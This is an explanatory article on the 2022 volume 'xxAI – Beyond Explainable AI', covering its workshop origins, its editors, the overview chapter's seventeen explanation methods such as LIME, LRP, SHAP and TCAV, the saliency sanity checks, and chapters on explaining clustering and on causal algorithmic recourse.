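# xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI (2022): the volume, its overview of methods and its reception

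## Where the volume came from and what its editors wanted

*xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI* is a collection of research papers on explainable AI (XAI), edited by Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues and published by Springer in April 2022. XAI is research on methods that let people understand why a machine learning model gives its outputs. The 397-page book is open access. It grew out of a one-day workshop in July 2020 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. By then the best-known product of XAI was the heatmap, which marks the parts of a photograph that counted most towards an image classifier's decision, and the editors wanted the field to go further.

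### Black boxes and heatmaps

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. In image classification, the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is a list of scores, one for each class, such as "dog" or "fish". The arithmetic uses the network's parameters, or weights, often many millions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. Anyone with access to the network can print out every weight, but this does not explain the decision, because a single weight rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. Such a network is therefore called a "black box". *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI* notes that even skilled experts may not fully understand such a model.

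High accuracy does not remove the problem. *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* gives the example of a medical classifier, which can name the right tumour type by relying on a text mark at the border of the scan. If the test images carry the same marks, its test score will be high.

*A historical perspective of biomedical explainable AI research* distinguishes two broad families of XAI methods. The first consists of models that are interpretable from the start, such as short decision trees. The second consists of post-hoc methods, which explain a black-box model after training without changing it. Many post-hoc methods produce an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. One simple way to get these numbers is the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the class score would change if the pixel's value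 changed very slightly. Another is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer to the pixels, keeping the total constant. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, dates LRP to 2015 and credits it to a team under Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek, who later became two of the book's six editors.

A heatmap, or saliency map, shows an attribution as a picture with the same shape as the photograph. The pixels with the largest numbers stand out. Some heatmaps show only the size of each number, while others use one colour for pixels that raised the score and another for pixels that lowered it. If the bright spot is on the text mark instead of the tumour, a developer learns that the classifier may be relying on the mark.

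Often, though, a heatmap highlights the place anyone would expect and still leaves a good deal open. Fong (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, described saliency methods as summaries of where a network "looks", which is separate from what the network extracts there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a photograph classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap marks the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered. Heatmaps for other bird species also nearly always mark the head or upper body. In a second example, a network estimates age from faces, and the heatmaps for a small child, a young adult and a person over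 60 all mark the eyes. Samek co-wrote the paper, which uses these examples to introduce a new method, but the examples show the limits of heatmaps even without that method.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, made the point more sharply in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). In her example, one image has two candidate labels, a dog and a musical instrument, and saliency alone does not explain why either label should apply.

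A heatmap also doesn't show what would have changed the decision, such as whether the network would still have answered "Northern Flicker" if the stripe had been yellow. Explanations that do this are called counterfactual. The lack of this information has practical effects. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online study in which participants saw LRP heatmaps and then had to predict a network's output on new images. The heatmaps helped participants notice some features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little with the predictions.

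### The sanity checks of 2018

A more basic doubt was whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which the xxAI editorial cites, tested this by destroying what networks had learned and checking whether the heatmaps changed. In a linear model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is the pair (w₁, w₂), so a gradient explanation consists of the weights and changes when they do. A method whose output does not depend on the weights cannot help anyone debug the model.

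For their parameter randomisation test, the researchers took a trained network and replaced its weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs. After each step they recomputed the heatmap for the same picture and measured how closely it resembled the original. They also randomised one layer at a time and kept the others fixed.

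In their data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled a 7. They trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. It could do so only by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give a medical example, arguing that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it never explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

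Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient back through the network but sets negative values to zero on the way. In the parameter test, the heatmaps from both failed methods did not change, however much of the network the team randomised.

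Two other methods were tested: gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Their results were mixed. After several rounds of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the test picture, but the signs of the numbers were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random.

An ordinary edge detector, which involves no model and no training, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. The researchers traced the similarity to two causes. First, multiplying a gradient by the input copies the input's structure into the heatmap. Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the gradient, so a white digit on a black background keeps its outline. The second cause is the network's architecture. They derived that, in a network with a single 3×3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends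 on which neighbouring units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up even when the filter is random. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

The test is still in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the heatmaps of a new image classifier. But it now carries less weight as a judgment of particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. On purpose-built tasks with several objects in each image, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed.

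After the book appeared, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) added two objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One concerns the similarity index SSIM, which contains the factor (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If the heatmaps are pure noise, the covariance is zero and the factor shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to zero when the variances are large relative to C₂. The sanity checks count low similarity as success, so a meaningless heatmap gets an excellent score.

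Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful heatmap should leave that pixel blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomisation but beat the gradient methods when the team blurred the regions marked as important and tracked the class score.

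Samek and Müller, who are among the authors, had a stake in the result because LRP is their method. But the argument about noise is a proof about the measure, so it holds whichever method benefits. Binder and colleagues also accept the 2018 premise that a good explanation should be sensitive to the model's parameters, but they object to using this one test to rank or reject methods. Their criticism does not undermine the warning against judging heatmaps by eye.

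### From the workshop to the book

Samek and Müller had already edited one collection on the subject, with Grégoire Montavon, Andrea Vedaldi and Lars Kai Hansen. *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* appeared in the same Springer series in September 2019. Its 22 chapters covered the case for transparency, methods and their evaluation, applications, and software. Fraunhofer HHI (2022), the Berlin institute where Samek heads the artificial intelligence department, announced *xxAI* as the successor that "goes a step further".

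The workshop, titled "XXAI: Extending Explainable AI Beyond Deep Models and Classifiers", took place on 18 July 2020, between the two books. Although the book's subtitle places the workshop in Vienna, the conference met online that year, with posters presented in Zoom rooms. The abstract on ICML's *XXAI* page lists "robust heatmap-based explanations" of deep classifiers among the field's important successes, a generous description given the sanity checks of two years earlier. The organisers argued that explaining classifiers with heatmaps was too narrow for the needs of applications, and they set three aims.

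The organisers wanted explanation methods to extend beyond deep classifiers. They named random forests (large sets of decision trees that vote), unsupervised learning (finding groups or outliers in unlabelled data) and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). Methods for deep classifiers do not automatically work in these areas. Such methods can trace an image's class score back to its pixels, but a clustering algorithm may have no obvious score of that kind, and in a game the benefit of a move may appear only a hundred moves later.

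The editors wanted explanations to go beyond heatmaps and take forms that suit the people who receive them. These forms were structured explanations, systems that answer questions or hold a dialogue, and human-in-the-loop arrangements, in which a person contributes knowledge or judgement while the system learns or decides.

**"Beyond explaining"** means using an explanation for a further purpose, such as improving a model, verifying that it works as it should, or gaining insight into the data. With the tumour classifier, this work would begin after the heatmap had revealed the text mark.

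The programme listed under Samek's *Poster Session 2* (2020) included a paper of this last kind, by Anders and colleagues, on finding and unlearning spurious correlations in ImageNet. It also included a paper by Karimi and colleagues on algorithmic recourse, which means advising people on how to get a better decision from a model. A chapter of the book also covers this topic.

The volume opens with an eight-page editorial (Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues, 2022, in *XxAI*), whose section headings cover the motivation for XAI, the field's past and present, and the structure of the book. The editorial restates the workshop's aims of extending the field beyond heatmaps of image classifiers to other kinds of model and other forms of explanation, and beyond explaining models to improving them. The publisher's description repeats the workshop's closing hope of learning how current methods need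 to improve and what theory XAI needs. It also adds causality, law, fairness and climate science, which the workshop abstract had not mentioned.

The contents page in dblp's *xxAI@ICML 2020*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, lists 18 chapters in four parts.

| Part | Chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial | 1 | 3–10 |
| Current Methods and Challenges | 3 | 13–88 |
| New Developments in Explainable AI | 11 | 91–339 |
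| An Interdisciplinary Approach to Explainable AI | 3 | 343–396 |

Most of the research that addresses the three aims is in the long third part, which has chapters on unsupervised learning, reinforcement learning, image generators and the use of explanations to improve or compress networks. Random forests, the first item on the workshop's list, do not appear in any chapter title. The last part, on law, fairness and the pragmatics of explanation, does not correspond to any of the three aims.

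### Whose programme it was

Andreas Holzinger is listed first among the editors, and readers often cite the volume under his name, but its aims came from a group. ICML's *Workshops* page lists five organisers, in the order Samek, Holzinger, Ruth Fong, Taesup Moon and Müller, and the workshop began with Samek's *Opening Remarks* (2020). Randy Goebel, second on the book's cover, is not on that list. The announcement from Fraunhofer, Samek's employer, presents the book as Samek and Müller's and mentions the other four as co-editors.

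The *Preface* (2022) by Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues lists the six editors at six different institutions: Holzinger at the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna, Goebel at the University of Alberta, Fong at Princeton, Moon at Seoul National University, Müller at the Technical University of Berlin and Samek at Fraunhofer. The publisher's description includes "causability" among the book's concepts. This is Holzinger's term for how well an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding in a particular context of use.

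All six editors signed the editorial. Of the other chapters, Samek is an author of three, Holzinger of two and Müller of one, while Fong, Goebel and Moon wrote none. Holzinger and Samek share one chapter, the overview of XAI methods that follows the editorial.

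## The overview chapter and its seventeen methods

*Explainable AI Methods* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2022), which follows the editorial, describes seventeen methods for beginners, especially application engineers and data scientists who have to pick one for their own model. The other authors are Christoph Molnar, Przemyslaw Biecek and Samek, and some of the material comes from a seminar that Holzinger has taught in Graz since 2015. Almost every entry explains the idea behind the method, links to code, and discusses strengths and weaknesses.

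### Methods that only query the model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the black box near a single input with a model simple enough to read. It is model-agnostic, meaning that it needs only the black box's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by splitting the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. They make many copies of the input with random parts removed and let the black box score each copy. Then they fit a linear model, which gives each part a weight, by minimising

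Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the black box's score for the copy z, and g(z′) is the linear model's score, computed from a list of the parts still present. The factor π(z) shrinks as the copy gets less like the original, so the fit matters most for copies close to the original. The linear model may use only a fixed number of parts, and their weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier relied on such words. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

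Holzinger and colleagues name as a drawback that LIME explains the substitute and not the model itself. If the substitute fits the model poorly, the explanation is poor too, and a good fit may need many samples and a lot of computing. Random sampling can also produce different explanations for the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues had called their method fairly robust to sampling noise because samples far from the input get little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also identifies sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

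GraphLIME adapts LIME to graph neural networks, which work on nodes and the links between them. It fits a non-linear model to the features of neighbouring nodes. Anchors looks for an if-then rule that keeps the prediction the same whatever the other features are, for example "if income is above 50,000 and there are no past defaults, then approve". A good rule holds for nearly all the cases it covers and covers many of them. Finding one takes many calls to the model and a good deal of tuning.

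Two other methods remove parts of the input and watch the output. Prediction Difference Analysis (PDA) does this feature by feature, usually by averaging over the values the feature might have had, and records how far the class probability moves. Meaningful Perturbations, by Fong, searches for the whole region at once. Each pixel gets a number m between 0 and 1. At 1 the pixel stays as it is, and at 0 a constant colour replaces it; noise or blur can serve instead. The search looks for the mask that minimises

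f(altered image) + λ · Σ(1 − m)

so it tries to lower the class score while deleting as little as possible, and λ sets the price of deletion. If the picture shows a robin, the score should hold up until the mask removes the robin.

A search this free could settle on odd specks that change the network's output without hiding anything meaningful to a person. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists the precautions against this: a penalty on abrupt changes in the mask, a coarse mask enlarged to the size of the image, and small random shifts of the image during the search. Holzinger and colleagues note that the search needs far more computation than a method such as LRP, and that the altered pictures no longer look like natural images, so the network's reaction to them may be an artefact.

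### Methods that use the network's internals

LRP needs access to the weights and activations of the network, which lets it break one hard problem into many small ones. What it passes from layer to layer is "relevance", and the conservation equation keeps the total fixed:

Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽⁰⁾ = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₖ Rₖ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = … = f(x)

Rᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the relevance of pixel i, Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ that of neuron j in layer l, and f(x) the output score.

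The equation leaves open who gets what. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, let each neuron k pay its inputs in proportion to what they had contributed:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ the weight of its connection to k. Suppose the output score is 10, and three neurons contributed 8, 4 and −2 to it. They receive relevances of 8, 4 and −2, and the last one counts as evidence against the class. If the neuron with 8 got its own input from two pixels in the ratio 3 to 1, it sends them 6 and 2. A pixel that feeds several neurons adds up what it receives from each.

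Bach and colleagues stress that conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. For example, dividing the 10 in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions gives about 5.7, 2.9 and 1.4. These still add up to 10, but the neuron that counted against the class now appears to support it.

Holzinger and colleagues praise LRP for its speed, since it takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network, and for its theory. That theory is the next entry, Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD), which approximates each neuron's relevance by a first-order Taylor expansion around a point where the relevance is zero. Different choices of this point yield most of the LRP rules.

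This makes the method less flexible, because a new type of network may need new rules. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), only some of the rules guarantee conservation, and users have to adjust or mix them for each dataset. One common rule adds a small number ε to the denominator to suppress noise, so slightly less relevance arrives than was sent. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the problem of new architectures by passing relevance along the graph of elementary operations that software such as PyTorch already records to compute gradients.

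Integrated Gradients deals with a weakness of the plain gradient. Suppose a score rises in step with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At brightness 2 the gradient is zero, so the pixel gets no credit, although it raised the score from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

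IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the change in brightness of 2 gives the pixel its full credit of 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) shows that the attributions always add up to the difference between the scores for the input and the baseline. In practice, a sum over a few values of α replaces the integral.

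Integrated Gradients works only for differentiable models, which rules out decision trees. Holzinger and colleagues also warn that the choice of baseline strongly affects the result and that the straight line from the baseline to the input may pass through inputs unlike any in the data. They count "implementation invariance" in the method's favour, meaning that two networks that always give the same outputs get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP among the methods that lack this property, which the chapter's LRP entry does not mention.

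### Shapley values and their variants

Four of the seventeen methods ask how the prediction changes as the features become known one after another. They start from e(S), the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The order matters, because a feature may add little once another has supplied the same information. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, averages over all orders. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members:

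φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! ] · ( e(S ∪ {i}) − e(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. Here p is the number of features, and the factor in square brackets is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

For example, a model with two features, A and B, might have an expected prediction of 100 when neither is known, 140 when only A is known, 130 when only B is known and 160 when both are known. The 60-point difference between 100 and 160 is then shared between the two features.

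| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 140 − 100 = 40 | 160 − 140 = 20 |
| B first, then A | 160 − 130 = 30 | 130 − 100 = 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 25 |

Now suppose A is a person's age and B their income, and an analyst knows that age affects income but not the reverse. Asymmetric Shapley values (ASV) keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. A therefore comes first, so A gets 40 and B gets 20. Holzinger and colleagues recommend ASV for checking fairness, because SHAP would give no credit to a protected attribute that affects the score only through other features.

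Break-Down compares the individual orders, (40, 20) and (30, 30), instead of averaging them. A is worth 40 alone but only 30 after B, which shows that the two features interact, and the average of 35 hides this. Break-Down uses a rule of thumb to pick one order for its final figures. Shapley Flow also uses a causal graph, but it assigns credit to the graph's links rather than to the features, so an analyst can see how much of age's influence runs through income. The resulting diagram is readable only when there are few features.

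SHAP's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so twenty features already give more than a million. Exact calculation is therefore infeasible for a deep network on images, although fast versions exist for decision trees. SHAP also gives some credit to every feature that changes the prediction, however slightly, so its explanations can be long. Holzinger and colleagues suggest counterfactual explanations for readers who want shorter ones.

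### Explanations in other forms

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) lets a user ask about a concept that people have a word for. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use the example of stripes and zebras. The user collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some of the team's experiments needed only 30 images per concept. The user then runs both sets through the trained network, records the activations in one chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

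The next step is to move a zebra picture's activations slightly in that direction and see whether the zebra score rises. The sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the activations and h for the function that turns them into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive, so it describes the whole class and not one picture.

Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a meaningless set. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and test whether the TCAV scores differ from 0.5. Holzinger and colleagues instead describe a test of whether the sensitivity differs from zero. A beginner who tested the TCAV score against zero would accept almost any concept, because a random direction should raise the zebra score for about half the pictures.

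Domain experts can use TCAV without knowing much machine learning. For instance, they could check whether a wolf classifier relies on snow and, if so, add pictures of wolves without snow to the training data. However, collecting examples takes work, and abstract concepts are hard to picture; Holzinger and colleagues give the example of "happiness". They add that the technique may work less well in shallow networks and applies mainly to images.

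Of the remaining four, XGNN builds small graphs, node by node, that a graph neural network strongly assigns to a given class. Textual Explanations of Visual Models trains a network to describe a picture in sentences and rewards it for mentioning features that distinguish the picture's class from others. Causal Models, by Madumal and colleagues, explains why a reinforcement learning agent did or did not take an action, by comparing the chains of events that would have followed. It was tested only on very small problems. X-NeSyL (Explainable Neural-Symbolic Learning) penalises an image classifier during training when the object parts it relies on do not match a diagram of expert knowledge.

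### What the selection favours

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, separate attributions from explanations that use concepts, rules, examples or counterfactuals. By this division, eleven of the seventeen methods are attributions: LIME, GraphLIME, PDA, Meaningful Perturbations, LRP, DTD, Integrated Gradients and the four Shapley methods. Shapley Flow is a borderline case because it scores links. According to its announcement on idw, a German science news service, the book would cover topics far beyond classical XAI research, but its survey of methods consists mostly of attributions, the kind of explanation the workshop was meant to extend.

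Some of this is reasonable in an introduction, because attributions were the explanations engineers were using. The LRP entry also touches on the volume's wider aims by describing versions for clustering and outlier detection, and uses in correcting or shrinking a network. The chapter has no entry for counterfactual explanations of ordinary classifiers, although it recommends them.

Several methods come from people who wrote the chapter or edited the book. Samek and Müller helped to develop LRP and DTD, Break-Down is Biecek's, and Meaningful Perturbations is Fong's. LRP gets one of the longest entries, and the evidence for calling it trustworthy and robust is a comparison that Samek co-wrote. The discussion of Break-Down lists weaknesses of SHAP but none of Break-Down itself. The entries on LRP and Meaningful Perturbations do describe real drawbacks, though, and outsiders could reasonably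 have included all four methods in a similar list.

The omissions are harder to defend. Holzinger and colleagues set aside gradient-based sensitivity analysis and older occlusion methods in a footnote, where they cite only "various disadvantages" and refer to other papers, including one by Montavon, Samek and Müller. Yet the plain gradient had passed the sanity checks of 2018, as had GradCAM, which has no entry. The chapter also does not compare the seventeen methods side by side, although its stated purpose is to help readers choose. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on choices such as the baseline, the path or the meaning of a "missing" feature. Readers of the overview have to gather these from separate entries.

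### Two pitfalls

The volume's next chapter, by Molnar and colleagues, includes some of the warnings missing from the overview. It describes mistakes in using model-agnostic methods, two of which are directly relevant to the overview.

One problem arises when features depend on each other. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, and if they vary features separately, they can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data contained nothing like this, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but it still affects the explanation. Molnar and colleagues advise checking for dependence before interpreting a model, and using more than linear correlation to do so, because it can be close to zero even for strongly dependent features.

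A possible remedy is to fill in missing values only from realistic cases, in this example from other 20-year-olds. But if a model uses income and ignores age, knowing someone's age still changes their expected income, and therefore the expected prediction, so age gets credit for a decision in which it played no part. Varying features separately reflects only how the model uses them, whereas filling in realistic values also reflects how the features are related in the data. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

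The overview mixes the two versions. Holzinger and colleagues define e(S) by the realistic version, but they also make two statements that apply to the other one: they warn that SHAP uses unrealistic cases, and they say that an attribute with no direct effect on the score gets zero.

The second pitfall is to read an explanation of a model as an account of what causes what in the world. Molnar and colleagues generated data in which three of five features did not cause the target. A linear model accounted for 94% of the variation, yet it gave all five features weights of nearly equal magnitude, between 0.32 and 0.34. These weights were not an error, because a feature can help predict the target without causing it. For example, a diagnostic model may rely on fever, but lowering the fever does not cure the infection. A causal reading needs defensible assumptions about how the data arose. This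 also applies to ASV and Shapley Flow, which require the user to supply the causal graph.

### The outlook

Holzinger and colleagues nevertheless expect future methods to capture causal dependencies. They also want researchers to measure causability, though they do not use the word, and they name effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction as the criteria. Such a measure tests how well an explanation works for a person rather than testing the model. A heatmap might help the engineer who built a tumour classifier but be of little use to the doctor who has to act on the classifier's output.

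They also call for interfaces through which an expert can ask "what if" questions, such as whether the diagnosis would stand if a blood value were normal. Of the seventeen methods, Causal Models comes closest to this, since it answers "why" and "why not" questions. The authors also want a human in the loop because, in their view in 2022, even the best algorithms lacked conceptual understanding, but they add that a person's input helps sometimes, not always. Their entry on X-NeSyL gives some reasons why it might not help: expert knowledge can be hard to collect, experts may contradict each other, and any knowledge they agree on restricts what the network can learn.

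## Four chapters that put the programme to work

Most methods in the overview start from a classifier's output score. A clustering algorithm has no such score, but its user may still want to know which features put an item in its group. In *Explaining the Predictions of Unsupervised Learning Models*, Montavon, Kauffmann and colleagues (2022) construct a score and explain it with LRP. Samek and Müller are co-authors, and Montavon had presented the approach at the workshop as *XAI Beyond Classifiers* (2020).

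### Rewriting a clustering as a network

The k-means algorithm describes each cluster by its centre, the average of its members, and assigns every point to the nearest centre. The distance to that centre makes a poor score, because it shrinks as membership gets clearer and ignores the other clusters. Montavon and colleagues therefore use a difference of squared distances:

f(x) = minₖ ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖²

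Here μ_c is the centre of the point's own cluster, and the minimum runs over the centres μₖ of the other clusters. The score is zero on the border between two clusters and grows as the point moves deeper into its own cluster.

Both squared distances contain the term ‖x‖², which cancels. For each rival cluster this leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

hₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ, where wₖ = 2(μ_c − μₖ) and bₖ = ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

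These sums form one layer of a neural network, and a second layer picks the smallest. The network needs no training and reproduces the original assignments exactly.

Suppose the centres are (0,0) and (4,0) and the point is (1,3). The squared distances are 10 and 18, so the score, their difference, is 8. The formula gives the same result, −8·1 + 0·3 + 16 = 8, and the second coordinate has no influence because its coefficient is 0. But that coordinate accounts for 9 of the 10 units of squared distance to the nearer centre, so an explanation of that distance alone would have emphasised the wrong feature.

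LRP divides the score among the rival clusters, giving the nearest the largest share, and then divides each share among the features in proportion to their squared weights. With only two clusters, every point gets the same split between features, because the weights do not depend on the point. The rule also never gives a feature of a clustered point a negative share, so the explanation cannot show that a feature counts against the assignment.

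The chapter treats outliers in a similar way. Kernel density estimation measures how close a point x lies to the rest of the data by averaging exp(−γ‖x − u‖²) over all data points u, where γ sets how fast a data point's influence fades with distance. Far from the data this average is practically zero, so the team uses its negative logarithm, divided by γ, which keeps growing with distance. This quantity behaves like a soft minimum of the squared distances, and LRP can divide it among the features.

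Explaining why a point counts as normal is harder. A sufficiently unusual value in any one feature makes exp(−γ‖x − u‖²) nearly zero, so every feature would get equal credit for every point. Montavon and colleagues avoid this by replacing the exponential with a sum of randomly chosen cosine functions, though the resulting network only approximates the original model.

The chapter applies the method to the yearly spending of 440 customers of a wholesaler. It puts the spending on a logarithmic scale and groups the customers into six clusters. Customer 339 stands out as an outlier.

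| Spending (monetary units) | Fresh | Milk | Grocery | Frozen | Detergents and paper | Delicatessen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 339 | 3 | 333 | 7,201 | 15,601 | 15 | 550 |
| Average in its cluster | 616 | 3,176 | 6,965 | 1,523 | 1,414 | 135 |
| Average of all customers | 12,000 | 5,796 | 7,951 | 3,072 | 2,881 | 1,525 |

LRP attributed most of the customer's outlier score to frozen goods and surprisingly little to fresh goods, although the customer had bought almost no fresh goods. The cluster explanation resolved this, since low spending on fresh goods was the main reason for the customer's assignment to the cluster and was normal within it. Montavon and colleagues guess that the cluster consists of small shops without much refrigeration, but LRP does not show this, and it fits badly with a customer who spent five times the average on frozen goods.

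For images, the team applied both models to the activations of a trained network. In a photograph of a wooden panel, the grain counted towards classing the panel as normal, and a scratch counted towards classing it as an outlier. In a kitchen scene, the clusters separated the tops of the bar chairs from their legs, which exposed a weakness in how the network represented chairs. These explanations are still heatmaps, so the chapter extends XAI to a new kind of model without changing the form of explanation.

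The evidence consists of individual cases and includes no quantitative comparison with other explanation methods. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that validation is an open problem. The usual test removes the features marked as important and checks whether the score falls, but removing part of an image can create a new anomaly and raise the outlier score. The same model may also have several equivalent networks, which could yield different explanations. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) extends the idea beyond unsupervised learning to classifiers that work by comparing distances.

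### Advice for a rejected applicant

A heatmap of a loan decision might show that savings mattered, but a rejected applicant also needs to know what to do. *Towards Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, von Kügelgen et al., 2022) argues that such advice, called recourse, cannot simply be taken from a counterfactual explanation.

In their example, a bank grants a loan if salary + 5 × savings is at least 225,000 dollars. The applicant earns 75,000 and has saved 25,000, so the total is 200,000. A counterfactual explanation describes the most similar person who would get the loan, which might be someone with the same savings and a salary of 100,000, or someone with the same salary and savings of 30,000.

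But a change in salary also affects savings. Suppose people save 30% of their salary, plus or minus an amount that depends on their circumstances:

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

For this applicant U is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If the salary rises to 85,000 and U stays the same, savings rise to 28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000. A raise of 10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the 25,000 given in the counterfactual explanation. The effect runs only from salary to savings, because putting more money in the bank does not raise anyone's salary, and a correlation between the two would not reveal this direction.

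Advice that ignores side effects can also fail. In another of the chapter's examples, a farming team that wants a higher rice yield learns that a field at a higher altitude would do better. But moving up 100 metres lowers the temperature by about 1 °C, and the colder field may yield no more than the old one.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of over similar people:

minimise cost(a), subject to h(x(a)) ≥ 0.5

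Here a is an action, h is the model's estimated probability of a favourable decision, and x(a) describes the applicant after the action and all its consequences. Computing x(a) requires a structural causal model, which has an equation for every feature, like the one for savings.

This requirement leads to the chapter's negative result that, in general, nobody can guarantee the advice will work without knowing the true equations, even if they know which features affect which. Suppose that at every salary, half of all people save 2,500 more than 30% of their salary and half save 2,500 less. In one world, people who save more than 30% continue to do so after a raise. In another, everyone who crosses a salary of 80,000 switches from one half to the other. Surveys and experiments would give the same overall figures in both worlds. But after the raise to 85,000, the applicant has savings of 28,000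 in the first world and gets the loan. In the second, the applicant has only 23,000 and is again 25,000 short.

The chapter offers two ways to cope, which the team had introduced in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020). Both assume that the causal graph is known. The first also assumes that personal circumstances add a fixed amount to each feature, as U does above, which rules out the second world. It averages over many equations that fit the data and recommends the easiest action that is likely enough to succeed for this applicant. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates how the action would turn out for similar people. In the example, it would estimate the chance of success at one half.

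The researchers tested these methods on artificial models with three variables and on a seven-variable model of loan approval based on the German Credit dataset. The loan model was semi-synthetic, so they could check the advice against known causal equations. Methods that relied on a single best estimate of the equations often gave advice that failed or required larger changes than necessary. When a person's unmeasured circumstances did more than add a fixed amount to a variable, the method based on similar people worked better. The experiments support allowing for uncertainty about the equations, but no real applicant followed the advice, and a bank would first need a correct causal graph.

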